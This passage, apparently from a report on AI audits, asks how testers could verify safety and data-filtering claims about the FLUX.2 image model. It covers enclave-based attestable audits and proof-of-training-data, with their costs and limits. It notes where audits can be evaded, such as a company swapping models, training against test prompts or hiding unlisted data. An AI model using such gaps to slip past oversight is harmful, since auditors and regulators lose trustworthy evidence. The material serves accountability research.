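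Testing a model without its outer checks still measures the combined effects of data filtering and safety fine-tuning. To separate them, the tester needs a version saved before the safety fine-tuning, such as the early versions Cinder received. To measure the effect of the data filter alone, the company would have to train a second model on unfiltered data, which is expensive for a large model. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2.

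Testers with access to the weights on the company's premises can also fine-tune the model and record how quickly a subject returns. This test is missing for FLUX.2. It measures how durable a safeguard is but can't show what was in the training data, because a model can also quickly learn a subject it has never seen, as the Sprigatito test showed.

Testing a claim about filtering directly requires access to the dataset. A child protection organisation could check the private images against its hash lists and report the number of matches. Like the hash search of LAION-5B, this would find only catalogued images. No such lists exist for violence or nudity, so someone would have to examine a sample. If 3,000 random images contained no violence, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1 million images in a dataset of 1 billion.

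Even with this access, the company could give the tester a safer model than the one customers use, or a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on. Researchers have proposed a technical solution to each problem.

### Secure hardware that certifies a test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted, so that even the computer's owner can't read it or interfere. The chip can sign a statement about the software running inside, using a secret key that nobody can extract.

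The auditor first agrees on the test program and test data with a regulator. The procedure then has three steps.

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the company uploads an encrypted copy, and software inside the enclave compresses it. The enclave publishes a certificate linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The company and the auditor check the chip's signature, then use the key to send in the model and the test. Neither can see what the other sent. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a certificate that binds it to the hashes of the model, test program and test data. The certificate goes into a public log.
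3. **Use.** The company loads the model into an enclave that serves customers. The enclave compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a certificate linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Changing even one weight would change the model's hash, so the company can't quietly substitute another model.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using the 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

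| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as 5 times, but have not tested this.

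The loss of accuracy matters because a certificate can prove that the tested model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The uncompressed model, which ran on the graphics processor, did better on general knowledge. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are too imprecise to show whether the models behave alike, since they represent 12 and 13 answers to 500 prompts.

The prototype did not include an image model. FLUX.2 dev has 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the Llama model, and its sample code runs the network 50 times for each picture. The enclave would also need a classifier to judge the pictures, and because it releases only the overall result, nobody could check a sample of the classifier's decisions. Generating CSAM would presumably still be illegal even if the pictures stayed sealed inside the enclave.

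A certified test would still resolve one of the doubts about FLUX.2, because the auditor could hide the prompts from the company, which then couldn't train against them. However, the certificate covers only what runs inside the enclave, so it would not cover a prompt or image check that runs elsewhere. It also can't make a weak test more informative, and everyone involved must trust the hardware maker.

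### Proving what data a model was trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the other doubt, whether the dataset the company presents is the one it used. Its goal is a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

The procedure starts before training, when the developer commits to a seed in a way that the verifier can check. The seed is a starting value that determines the random numbers used in training, for example to set the first weights and shuffle the data. Because of this commitment, the developer can't later pick a seed that makes a false record look plausible.

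During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed with the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers differently.

Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so Choi and colleagues also use a test that needs less. Just after a model has trained on an item, its error on that item is temporarily lower than on similar items it has not seen. At each checkpoint, the verifier measures the model's error on the items the developer claims to have just used. If the developer listed harmless pictures but never trained on them, the drop in error will be missing.

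To check the claim "we removed category X", the verifier has to rule out extra images that the developer used but left off the list. The low-compute test can't check images that the verifier doesn't have. Repeating a stretch of training can expose them, but only if that stretch contains some. Suppose a training run has 2,000 stretches, five of them contain unlisted images, and the verifier repeats 20 at random. That takes about 1% of the original training compute and has only about a 5% chance of including at least one of the five. If the unlisted images were spread through the whole run, every stretch would contain some, and the verifier would be much more likely to notice.

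In the researchers' experiments, the procedure caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on earlier proofs of this kind. The experiments used language models much smaller than today's leading ones and did not test image generators. A diffusion model's error on a picture varies with the random noise added to it, so a verifier would probably have to average many measurements for each image.

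The proof establishes which data the developer used, but someone still has to search that data for category X. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures made by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, so a complete history would also have to cover the data used to train those models.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors should have by default. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need the model's weights to run stronger attacks and to fine-tune it. They argue that auditors also need information about how the company built the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open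 when auditors need more.

The case for deeper access is strong for these claims, because no number of prompts can show what a company removed from its data. But companies have good reasons to be careful. A leaked copy of the weights would let anyone run the model without filters, and the company could never recall it. Black Forest Labs obtained some of its data under confidential agreements and some from customers' use of its service, so an auditor who browsed the dataset might see private material.

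Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors work on the company's premises under contract. Hardware enclaves could reduce the risk of leaks further, though they have had security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that nobody has to rely on a single maker. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model and the test.

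Black Forest Labs could answer several open questions about FLUX without new technology. It could let Cinder publish a report with absolute failure rates and the number of prompts per model. It could also invite the Internet Watch Foundation to run its hash list over the dataset on the company's own computers and announce only the number of matches. Neither step would expose the weights or identify a supplier. The company might still hesitate, because any confirmed match would mean it had held illegal images, but Amazon has already disclosed such a count for its training data.
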